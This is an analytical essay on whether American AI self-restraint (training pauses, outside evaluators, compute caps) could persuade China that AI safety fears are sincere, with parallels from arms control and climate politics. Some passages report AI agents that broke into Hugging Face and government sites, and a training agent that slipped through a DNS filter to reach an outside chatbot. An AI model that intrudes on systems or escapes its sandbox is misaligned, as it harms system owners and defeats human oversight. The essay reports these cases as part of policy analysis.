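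Bauschard accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objected that Amodei feared AI might escape human control, yet assumed when discussing China that it would remain a weapon people could control. This criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei mentioned both possibilities in the sentence Bauschard quotes. Bauschard's stronger point is that if American companies seemed close to a decisive advantage, Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

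Others thought the plan too generous to China or too timid. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. A slowdown alone would help whoever is behind, so Leavy and the Chinese critics can both be partly right, about different parts of the plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would reverse Amodei's order. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", then hard negotiation. He would resume development and try to slow China down only if that failed.

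#### What is left to cooperate on?

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out a practical difficulty to the Associated Press. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Some forms of cooperation don't depend on chips. Amodei told CBS News that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested that the two countries define urgent safety concerns together and share research.

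A joint slowdown is harder to imagine on Amodei's terms. His model is the Cold War, when arms control and trade controls coexisted. In the 1970s, Washington negotiated missile limits with Moscow while CoCom kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union. But by then the Soviet Union had roughly as many missiles as the United States, so a freeze did not leave it behind. China would have to accept second place in AI and give up hope of buying the chips to catch up, in return for an American slowdown that would end as soon as China came close.

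### Would the essay have fared better without its China clauses?

We can't know how a different essay would have been received in September, but two earlier texts offer partial comparisons. The March 2023 letter called for a pause and did not mention keeping chips from China, and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi signed it. Amodei's January essay reached many Chinese readers without the passage that attacked the Communist Party, and it got a warm reception on technology sites.

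Even in September, some of the technology press skipped over the clauses. 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026), a summary on the portal Sina, has a headline about self-improving AI that may take over the internet within a year. It opens with what it calls the essay's one core claim, that frontier AI must slow down.

These cases suggest that the clauses caused much of the hostility. Hu's column supports this, since he accepted the warning about AI but attacked the effort to contain China. The comparison is imperfect, though, because state newspapers and technology sites have different jobs, and opinion of Anthropic had hardened since January.

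Anthropic's appeal of June 2026 is a useful comparison because Favaro and Clark asked for the means to pause AI development but not for chip controls. The Fudan authors still suspected the company of preparing for its stock market listing. Li Yong's argument about disappointing investments doesn't depend on the September call's chip clauses either. Without those clauses, the accusation of containment would probably have been weaker, and the accusation of commercial self-interest would have replaced it.

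Amodei's reputation would also have been an obstacle. In May, Anthropic had published its plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months, so readers could have filled in the missing clauses from memory. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect Beijing's position to depend more on experience than on wording. Singer thinks it may well change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

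The Chinese columnist She Zongming used a martial arts novel to explain Amodei's problem. In Jin Yong's *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*, fighters kill one another over a secret manual until the master Wang Chongyang wins it in a contest, locks it away and forbids his own disciples to study it. In DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, She Zongming calls the fears about AI well founded but says that Amodei is no Wang. Wang could settle the dispute because everyone respected his skill and character, he did not sell the manual for a living, and all the schools accepted him as a judge. Deleting the China clauses might have helped Amodei meet the last condition, but Anthropic would still have been selling AI.

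## What pure self-restraint would have to look like

Amodei expected a coordinated slowdown to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That makes the plan easier for Americans to accept. But a sceptic in Beijing would find it harder to believe that safety is the motive, because people who give up neither profits nor first place act in much the same way whether they fear AI or not.

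Pure self-restraint would be an act that fear explains much better than any other motive does. The conditions below each remove one rival explanation.

| Condition | What else could explain an act that fails it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| It costs real capability | Publicity, which anyone can afford | Essential |
| It binds whoever announces it | A wish to slow down competitors | Essential |
| It does not wait for China | A promise made in the expectation of a refusal | Essential |
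| It comes without new restraint of others | A trade of limits at home for support for containment | Essential |
| Outsiders can check it, preferably including Chinese ones | A secret decision to carry on | Essential |
| It is not sized to preserve the lead | A wish to stay first more cheaply | Helpful |
| It is hard to reverse | A gesture that lasts until attention moves on | Helpful |
| It brings no commercial gain | Marketing, or a coming share sale | Helpful |

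Pure self-restraint has to sacrifice capability because that is what an ambitious government or company wants most. Anthropic lost money when it banned Chinese-owned customers, but it could still build its next model as fast as before. An offer that depends on China's agreement risks little, as Baruch's promise to give up the bomb did, because the other side would probably refuse the terms.

Without outside inspections, nobody would know that the act of restraint had taken place. Having inspections matters more than the inspectors' nationality, but a Chinese official has little reason to take an American organisation's word, so Chinese or at least neutral inspectors are better.

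A slowdown designed to preserve the American lead is still some evidence that Americans fear AI, because an actor who wanted the largest possible lead would not shorten it. But it won't persuade someone whose complaint is that Americans will accept any limit except one that would put them in second place.

Reversibility matters more for promises than for things already done. In Fearon's terms, a company that has paused for two weeks has sunk a cost without tying its hands, because it can't get those weeks back but doesn't have to pause again.

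No company could pass a test that allowed no commercial gain, since almost anything a company does for safety improves its reputation. The Fudan authors came close to applying this test when they treated Anthropic's costly quarrel with the Pentagon as brand publicity. A fairer test would require the gain to be clearly smaller than the cost.

### The company acts of 2026

American AI companies took several steps in 2026 that were, or at least looked like, self-restraint. None of these steps meets all five conditions, though OpenAI's pauses come fairly close.

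| Condition | OpenAI's two pauses | Outside evaluators | Mythos Preview withheld | Agreed limits, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs capability | A little | Hardly any | No, mainly sales | Not yet |
| Binds the announcer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if others agree |
| Does not wait for China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear; it waits for other developers |
| No new restraint of others | Yes | OpenAI yes, Anthropic no | Partly; it shut out most other organisations | Yes |
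| Outsiders can check it | Barely | Yes, but no evaluator is Chinese | Yes | No checker named |
| Not sized to the lead | Yes, but too short to threaten it | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |
| Hard to reverse | No | Partly | No | No |
| No commercial gain | Mostly | Some good publicity | Some good publicity | Limits could protect the leaders |

#### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then restarted them case by case. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement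 learning run was still on hold, with no restart date.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which needed about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. At that rate, a fixed supply of chips can do about 17% less work if all of it is monitored. The company also moved safety and alignment jobs to its new, more secure systems first, as one would expect of people worried about safety.

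But the pause did not delay the next product for long. OpenAI had been cautious partly because its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and had launched the model by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the pause.

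The next pause began on 20 September. An agent in training, working on a search task, found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI later cited the incident in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its 18 November account of its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on that document, monitoring software detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Under the August rules, staff had to pause a suspicious job if they couldn't rule out a real problem within half an hour.

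OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the company's developer service ran as usual. It also reports that OpenAI would not resume the run in which the escape happened. The company would start a new run with more safety training, although the old one already penalised such escapes.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

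Together the pauses lasted about 26 days, or 10% to 14% of an American lead of six to nine months. The real loss was smaller, because much other research continued. Still, OpenAI gave up some capability without waiting for anyone else or asking for action against China, which cannot be said of most measures on either side.

A sceptic can explain the pauses without assuming that the companies feared catastrophe. An owner who cared only about output would still shut down a chemical plant to fix a leak. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a pause coordinated with competitors when the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save capacity. Such a company loses less by pausing because it can use the freed chips to serve customers, though there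 is no public evidence that OpenAI did so. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra also came the day before a White House meeting of AI executives.

The need for repairs explains the timing of the pauses quite well and the abandoned run less well, though a model that learns to escape from its training environment is also a poor product.

Outsiders could check very little of this. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigations of the July break-in, but the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's word for what stopped in August and September. The company also decided by itself when to restart. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

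OpenAI has since made it harder for its own staff to ignore a danger. On 28 September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without written evidence that it was safe. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes the procedure to Chinese investors. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the evidence and writes a dissent, and then any one of several senior reviewers can veto the run. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

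However, OpenAI's own executives hold all the vetoes, and the company can rewrite the procedure. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also lets the leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations. So the pauses are decent evidence about two short periods in 2026 but little evidence about what the company would do in a closer race.

#### The evaluators

*An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published in October, gives details of the scheme that Amodei had promised. Six METR staff members have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

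The idea had a partial precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement helps a suspicious reader, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a serious safety problem.

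Even with full access, an evaluator can miss things. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research by Anthropic and others that found a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals.

Outsiders have sometimes noticed a lot without special access. In September, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Two months later, it chose Transluce as one of its assessors.

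But evaluators only make it possible to check that a company has restrained itself. They don't slow anything down, so their value depends on there being some restraint to check. Anthropic's scheme also appeared in the same essay as a request for tighter chip controls. OpenAI's did not, so it is slightly better evidence, though OpenAI may have been keeping up with its competitor.

#### Withheld models and frozen training

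Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public was easier to check than the pauses, since anyone could find out that the model was not for sale. But although Anthropic lost sales, it gave up hardly any capability, because it had already trained the model and could use it to help build the next one.

A less well-known step was probably a bigger sacrifice. After Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. It also froze part of its reinforcement learning environment and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. This slowed work on new models at least a little, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the report doesn't specify how long the freeze lasted or what counted as essential.

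#### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls such limits necessary but also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, if they first showed that their safeguards were good enough.

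OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A better model gives the actual words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

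A Chinese critic should like that the proposal sets a ceiling rather than making everyone stop at the same time, because a ceiling would not freeze the present ranking.

But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They also argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious developers were not left behind. The proposal therefore binds nobody until others agree, and even a company with no fear of AI could have made it.

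### A government package that would pass

Companies took all of these steps. A Chinese observer can learn only a limited amount from them, because the pretext charge is largely about Washington, which decides on the chip controls. OpenAI's pauses also slowed OpenAI more than the United States as a whole, because Anthropic and Google were free to continue, whereas a law could bind every American developer.

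OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for measures that "shift incentives, facilitate monitoring and coordination", with detailed proposals to follow. Asking for regulation places little burden on a company until a government enacts it.

Congress could meet the conditions by capping the computing power that any American company may use to train a single model, requiring the companies to publish their compute records, and letting foreign observers check those records.

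#### Where to set the cap

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both define the most powerful models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies their definitions, but neither would make a good cap. California's definition starts at 10^26 operations, and Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, so a cap at that level would have left much of Anthropic's work unaffected. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so a cap there would forbid training models as large as those already on sale.

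Congress could instead set the cap at the largest training run that any American company had completed before the bill was published, so that nobody would gain by rushing through a bigger one. The cap would fall by half each year. It would have to cover reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stages of training, or companies would shift their work to reinforcement learning.

U.S. companies could also move their training abroad, so the cap would need to cover any company headquartered in the United States, wherever it trains. The 2023 chip rule has a similar clause for companies headquartered in China.

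#### Records and observers

An observer who knows how many chips a data centre contains can work out the most computing it could have done. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If a company's published training runs add up to much less, it has to account for the rest, for example with records of the customers it served.

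To make these checks, observers need chip counts, electricity readings and logs of which jobs ran when. They don't need the model or the code that trained it, so the risk of theft is smaller than it sounds. Companies already have some of these records. OpenAI manages its frontier research jobs through one central system, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞. The company's new guidelines require records of reinforcement learning that nobody can alter, as 卜 notes.

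The observers should come from several countries, including China, and should publish the same kind of statement about redactions that METR did.

Observers would also need some access to military computing. A cap that exempted classified training would have the same loophole that India's delegate saw in the nuclear inspection offer of the 1960s. The law would therefore have to cover models trained for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and observers would have to be allowed to count the chips at those organizations' sites, even if they saw nothing else. An American government would probably find this the hardest part to accept.

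#### How it would end

The cap should last at least two years, and the president should have no power to waive it. Repealing a law takes a majority in both houses of Congress, so the cap would be harder to undo than President Biden's reporting duty, which rested on an executive order. Lawmakers could raise the cap earlier if developers produced good evidence that they could control more powerful models, but they should not consider China's progress when making that decision.

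The package would only partly meet the condition about commercial gain. Training runs are expensive, and companies might welcome a law that spared them all the cost of the next one at the same time. Congress could reduce this benefit by requiring them to use part of the saved computing time for safety research. The published records would show whether they did.

### What it would cost

How much a cap on computing would slow AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from more computing and how much from better methods. Kaplan wrote that methods have dominated in recent years. For example, if better methods made each operation six times as productive every year and companies also increased their computing by half, a model's effective computing power would grow ninefold in a year.

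| Rule | Growth in effective computing power over a year | Delay after one year |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6 × 1.5 = 9 times | None |
| Cap fixed at today's largest run | 6 × 1 = 6 times | About 2 months |
| Cap that falls by half each year | 6 × 0.5 = 3 times | 6 months |

Ninefold growth in a year is the same as tripling every six months. A company that only triples its effective computing power in a year therefore finishes the year six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

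Under these assumptions, a fixed cap would require little sacrifice, so it would be fairly weak evidence of fear. The falling cap would deny an ambitious government most of what it wants. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace, an American lead of six months would disappear after one year, and a lead of nine months after a year and a half.

The actual delay would probably be shorter. American researchers would put more effort into methods, as Chinese researchers seem to have done when chips became scarce. Chinese companies would also have less to copy if American models improved more slowly.

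The United States would lose in other ways too. OpenAI argues that AI currently gives defenders of computer systems a brief advantage over attackers, and a cap would delay the better tools the defenders hope for. The armed forces would also wait longer for stronger models. China might use the delay to take the lead, and a government that adopted the cap would have to accept that risk.

### Could the old chip controls stay?

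A government could get most of these controls without accepting a cap. In the signalling model, a cap was weak evidence when it helped a government get controls it could not otherwise have had. But the chip controls of 2022 to 2024, the controls on chipmaking machines and the older entries on the Entity List all came years before any cap. An ambitious government would have these controls anyway, so it would gain nothing by adding a cap.

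This reasoning holds only if the old controls would have stayed in place without the cap. If Washington cited the cap as its reason for withdrawing permission for H200 sales, it would be using self-restraint to justify a new restriction on China.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is a harder case. It is only weeks old, so if Washington capped American training soon, people in Beijing would understandably see the two as one policy. Washington could suspend the rule while the cap lasted, or keep the rule and accept that the cap would be less convincing.

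Lifting all the export controls would be generous, but it wouldn't be much evidence that Washington fears AI. A government that wanted the tariff revenue would also sell chips, as the H200 sales suggest, and a frightened government might refuse to sell them because more chips mean more powerful models. Beijing would learn more about whether the United States wants to contain China, a separate question that American officials have answered fairly openly.

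A Chinese critic could reply that a cap helps those behind only if they can get enough chips to reach it. If they can't, the cap and the old controls together would freeze the ranking after all. This is less of a problem if the cap is low. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. By the same calculation as before, it could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days if it did nothing else. That is more than most of this year's Claude models took to train, and a falling cap would be easier to reach every year.

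Washington could therefore keep the existing chip controls, but it would have to separate them from its safety argument. The Commerce Department runs those controls and also houses CAISI, which tests AI models, so a different agency should enforce the cap. One option is the Department of Energy, which already guards nuclear secrets. Officials would have to keep justifying the chip controls on military grounds and never present the cap as the reason China should accept them.

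Congress would make this separation difficult. Members who disliked the cap would probably ask for tougher controls on China in return for their votes, and the cap's sponsors would be tempted to agree.

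## Would self-restraint be believed, and can a mutual deal replace it?

A suspicious observer in Beijing could explain away even a cap on American AI training. Perhaps American companies had run out of money or electricity and were presenting the shortage as restraint. Perhaps their methods had stopped improving, so they lost little by accepting the cap. The president might have wanted to please voters who dislike AI, or the armed forces might still be training AI in secret.

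None of these explanations is absurd, and together they weaken the signal considerably. In the earlier example, 40% of fearful states and 4% of ambitious ones would adopt a plain cap, and seeing one raised the analyst's estimate of the probability that Washington was afraid from 30% to 81%. Suppose the analyst now thinks each of the four explanations adds five percentage points to the share of ambitious states that would announce a cap. That share becomes 24%, and seeing a cap raises the estimate from 30% to only 42%. Inspections that ruled out a secret programme would raise it to 47%. Three separate acts, each as informative as the uninspected cap, would raise it to 66%, but only if the same explanation didn't cover all three.

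Some observers may think that ambitious states would announce a cap just as often as fearful ones. For these observers, an American cap would not be evidence that the fear is sincere, and the lack of one would not be evidence that it is insincere. Yet that lack is the main evidence for the third step of the pretext argument. Critics who would dismiss any American self-restraint can still call its absence unfair, but they can't use it to show that the fear is insincere.

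### Experiments on distrust

People often like a proposal less when an adversary makes it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In a 1980s experiment, researchers asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. That fell to 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and to 44% when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

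In a second experiment, at Stanford University, a concession seemed smaller to students once the university was ready to make it. The students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies active in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises. The university could sell some of the shares immediately, or set a deadline and sell all of them if South Africa had not reformed by then. When students heard that the university was about to set the deadline, 85% thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. When they heard it was about to make the immediate sale, only 40% thought so.

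Some of this distrust is reasonable. Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something bad for the Soviet Union, so Americans could infer something about the plan from knowing it was his. Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported in 2002 that Israeli Jews rated the same peace proposal lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. That reaction is harder to defend, because their own government had drafted the proposal.

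These experiments tested reactions to proposals, so they apply better to Amodei's essay than to a cap already in force. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, tested reactions to costly signals by giving 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament a hypothetical crisis. Public threats and troop movements both made a foreign leader seem more determined, as Fearon's theory predicts. How much the politicians believed the signals depended on their general views of foreign policy, but their military or political experience made little difference.

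Showing determination is easier than showing good intentions, however. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied reassurance through two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Concessions that involved a real sacrifice mostly changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so the public became more divided.

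None of these experiments was about AI or involved Chinese respondents. If the pattern holds for Chinese views on AI, an American cap would impress the Chinese scientists who already fear AI but have little effect on the editors of Global Times. It could still be valuable, because those scientists advise the government and could cite the cap when colleagues called the American warnings a trick.

### The biological weapons that America gave up

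On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He limited American research to defence and told the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks, which it destroyed over the next few years. The sacrifice was real but modest, because officials doubted that the weapons were very useful in war and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

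Soviet diplomats responded well. In 1971 Moscow dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing biological weapons but has no system of inspections.

Ken Alibek, however, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues in the Soviet weapons programme thought the Americans had simply hidden their work better. Alibek rose to be deputy head of the programme's supposedly civilian branch, but he joined in 1975, so he is a good witness to what the staff believed but not to why the Soviet government greatly expanded the programme in the 1970s, in violation of the treaty it had just signed.

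Washington was partly to blame for the disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false stories about a secret biological weapons programme. At the same time, the American government was trying to convince Moscow that it had ended its programme.

Disbelief may not have been the main cause, though. A Soviet leader who believed Nixon could also have seen an opportunity, since a secret arsenal is most useful when the other side has none. Self-restraint can fail because the rival distrusts it or because the rival believes it and takes advantage. American supporters of a lead over China worry about the second.

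### The "low-carbon plot"

Around 2010, some Chinese writers made the same accusation about climate policy that others now make about AI safety. Rich countries had pressed China to accept limits on its emissions at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. In 2010 Gou Hongyang published *低碳阴谋* (*Low-Carbon Plot*), which presented low-carbon policy as a Western scheme to hold back developing countries. Its subtitle refers to a life-and-death battle between China and the West. The sociologist John Chung-En Liu used the phrase "low-carbon plot" in the title of a 2015 study, which treats such books as a Chinese form of climate scepticism based on suspicion of the West.

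Ding Zhongli, a geologist and vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a more careful argument on state television in 2010. Ding calculated that the proposed emission limits would give people in rich countries much larger allowances than people in China, and asked whether the Chinese were not people too. The objection resembles the complaint that AI rules would keep countries in their present ranking, and it was a serious one whether or not anyone was plotting against China.

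The government never adopted the plot theory as policy. It had promised just before Copenhagen to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40% to 45% between 2005 and 2020. The accusation lost most of its influence over the following decade, and in 2020 Xi Jinping pledged that China would become carbon neutral before 2060.

Western self-restraint seems to have contributed less to this than China's own interests. The European Union had already committed itself by law to cutting its emissions by 20% whatever others did, and Gou's book came out anyway. The United States did much less, and a bill to cap its emissions died in the Senate in 2010. Terrible smog in Beijing in January 2013 gave the government a domestic reason to burn less coal. China also came to make more than 80% of the world's solar panels, so foreign climate policy now creates customers for Chinese factories. Xi made the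 2020 pledge six weeks before the United States left the Paris climate agreement, so he was not responding to American restraint.

The best evidence on the other side is the joint announcement of November 2014, in which President Obama promised to cut American emissions by 26% to 28% by 2025 and Xi promised that China's would peak around 2030. The American commitment may have made Xi's easier to defend at home. Both influences were at work by then, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

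Suspicion returned when Europe tried to make others pay for their emissions. In 2012 Beijing barred its airlines from joining an EU scheme that charged them for emissions on flights to Europe, and Chinese officials have since called the EU's carbon tariff protectionist. Americans have made such accusations too. Donald Trump wrote in 2012 that the Chinese had invented global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive.

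If AI follows this pattern, Chinese attitudes will depend more on what happens in China than on anything Washington gives up. A serious accident with a Chinese model could change attitudes to AI as smog changed attitudes to coal. But slowing AI down offers China no economic benefit comparable to the solar industry, so the change might take longer or require a worse shock.

### Binding both sides at once

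A mutual limit requires each government to assume less about the other's motives than self-restraint does. In the earlier model, an ambitious state that capped its own training lost 5 and gained nothing. If the rival accepts the same cap, and holding the rival back is worth 6, the ambitious state gains 1 overall. It would therefore sign even if it had no fear of AI. This makes signing poor evidence of fear, but the deal could work without anyone establishing whether the fear is real.

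Each side would need to know that the other was complying. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their land-based medium-range missiles, which allowed inspectors to live beside a missile factory in each country. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The Biological Weapons Convention also bound both countries, but it had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could cheat on a huge scale.

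China and the United States agree on some of the dangers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, with strong overlap on the need to tell users how a system works. The documents date from before Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, so the comparison doesn't cover US policy since then. Agreement about risks is also only a start, because the two countries could still disagree about who should slow down.

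### The 2026 talks

A near miss may have helped bring about talks between the two governments. CNN reported in September 2026 that an American military analyst had used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. According to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Neither government has linked the incident to the talks, but Wang points out that the two sides met two days after CNN's story.

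Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold government talks on AI. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue there, as part of the eighth round of their trade talks. Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue under the May agreement rather than the first ever. Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda, and China sent its negotiators despite American accusations about distillation earlier that month.

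By the end of Xi's state visit that week, the two countries had agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House text uses "super intelligence" where China's uses "AI".

#### The incident channel

The channel requires little trust in the other side's motives, because both countries want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. But they still have to decide what counts as an incident. Wang reports that they had not agreed on who judges whether a threat is serious, or on when a government must report one. China's insistence on reciprocity suggests that Beijing doesn't want Washington to define the terms alone.

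A government also can't report what its companies haven't told it. China Central Television (2026), in *中美AI “拐点”？*, describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health-data site in June. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australians on 10 September. If an American ally had to wait nearly three months, Chinese officials may wonder how soon they would hear about a similar breach.

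It is unclear whether the channel is in use. In the same programme, Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that it was already running. A week earlier, Wang had described it as still a concept. On 10 November, Bessent spoke only of an agreement to establish it.

#### What November produced

In that speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

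Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted rented computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's summary that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military AI.

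It doesn't mention a separate session of the dialogue either. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column by Gilad Abiri (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next round as due in November. Abiri wanted the two governments to go beyond comparing test methods and discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

| Commitment | What the two sides have made public | How anyone could check it |
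|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons use, November 2024 | Biden and Xi both affirmed it | No method announced |
| Regular AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments announced it, with a November round | By whether they meet and what they publish |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Both announced it, without defining an incident | Only after an incident, and perhaps not in public |
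| Humans in military AI decisions, November 2026 | Bessent described it; Xinhua's account leaves it out | No method announced |

The military pledge would be useful if it changed how armed forces behave. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. In the cargo ship case, a human was involved and the operation still nearly went ahead.

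The 2026 talks don't limit the training of frontier models, so they don't yet offer an alternative to self-restraint. They do show that Beijing will discuss AI risks with Washington while the chip controls remain, even in a week when the controls get tighter. But Chinese officials have not dropped their complaint. In an interview published after the September summit, Ambassador Xie Feng called for the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Xie also called technological decoupling a "real recipe for risk" and noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to stop the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

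### Trading pressure for a slowdown

Voluntary talks may never reach the subject of a slowdown. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten to slow China's AI development, and to drop that threat in exchange for a slowdown that binds both countries. The obvious way to slow China is to restrict its access to chips and rented computing power, because Washington already controls much of the supply.

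The proposal has one clear advantage over the chip controls of 2022 to 2024, which came with no offer to lift them if China agreed to limit AI. Its pressure would end when both sides slowed down, which gives China a way out. Observers could also judge the motives of the government applying the pressure by whether it stopped once China had agreed, since an ambitious government would readily make the threat but then find reasons to keep up the pressure.

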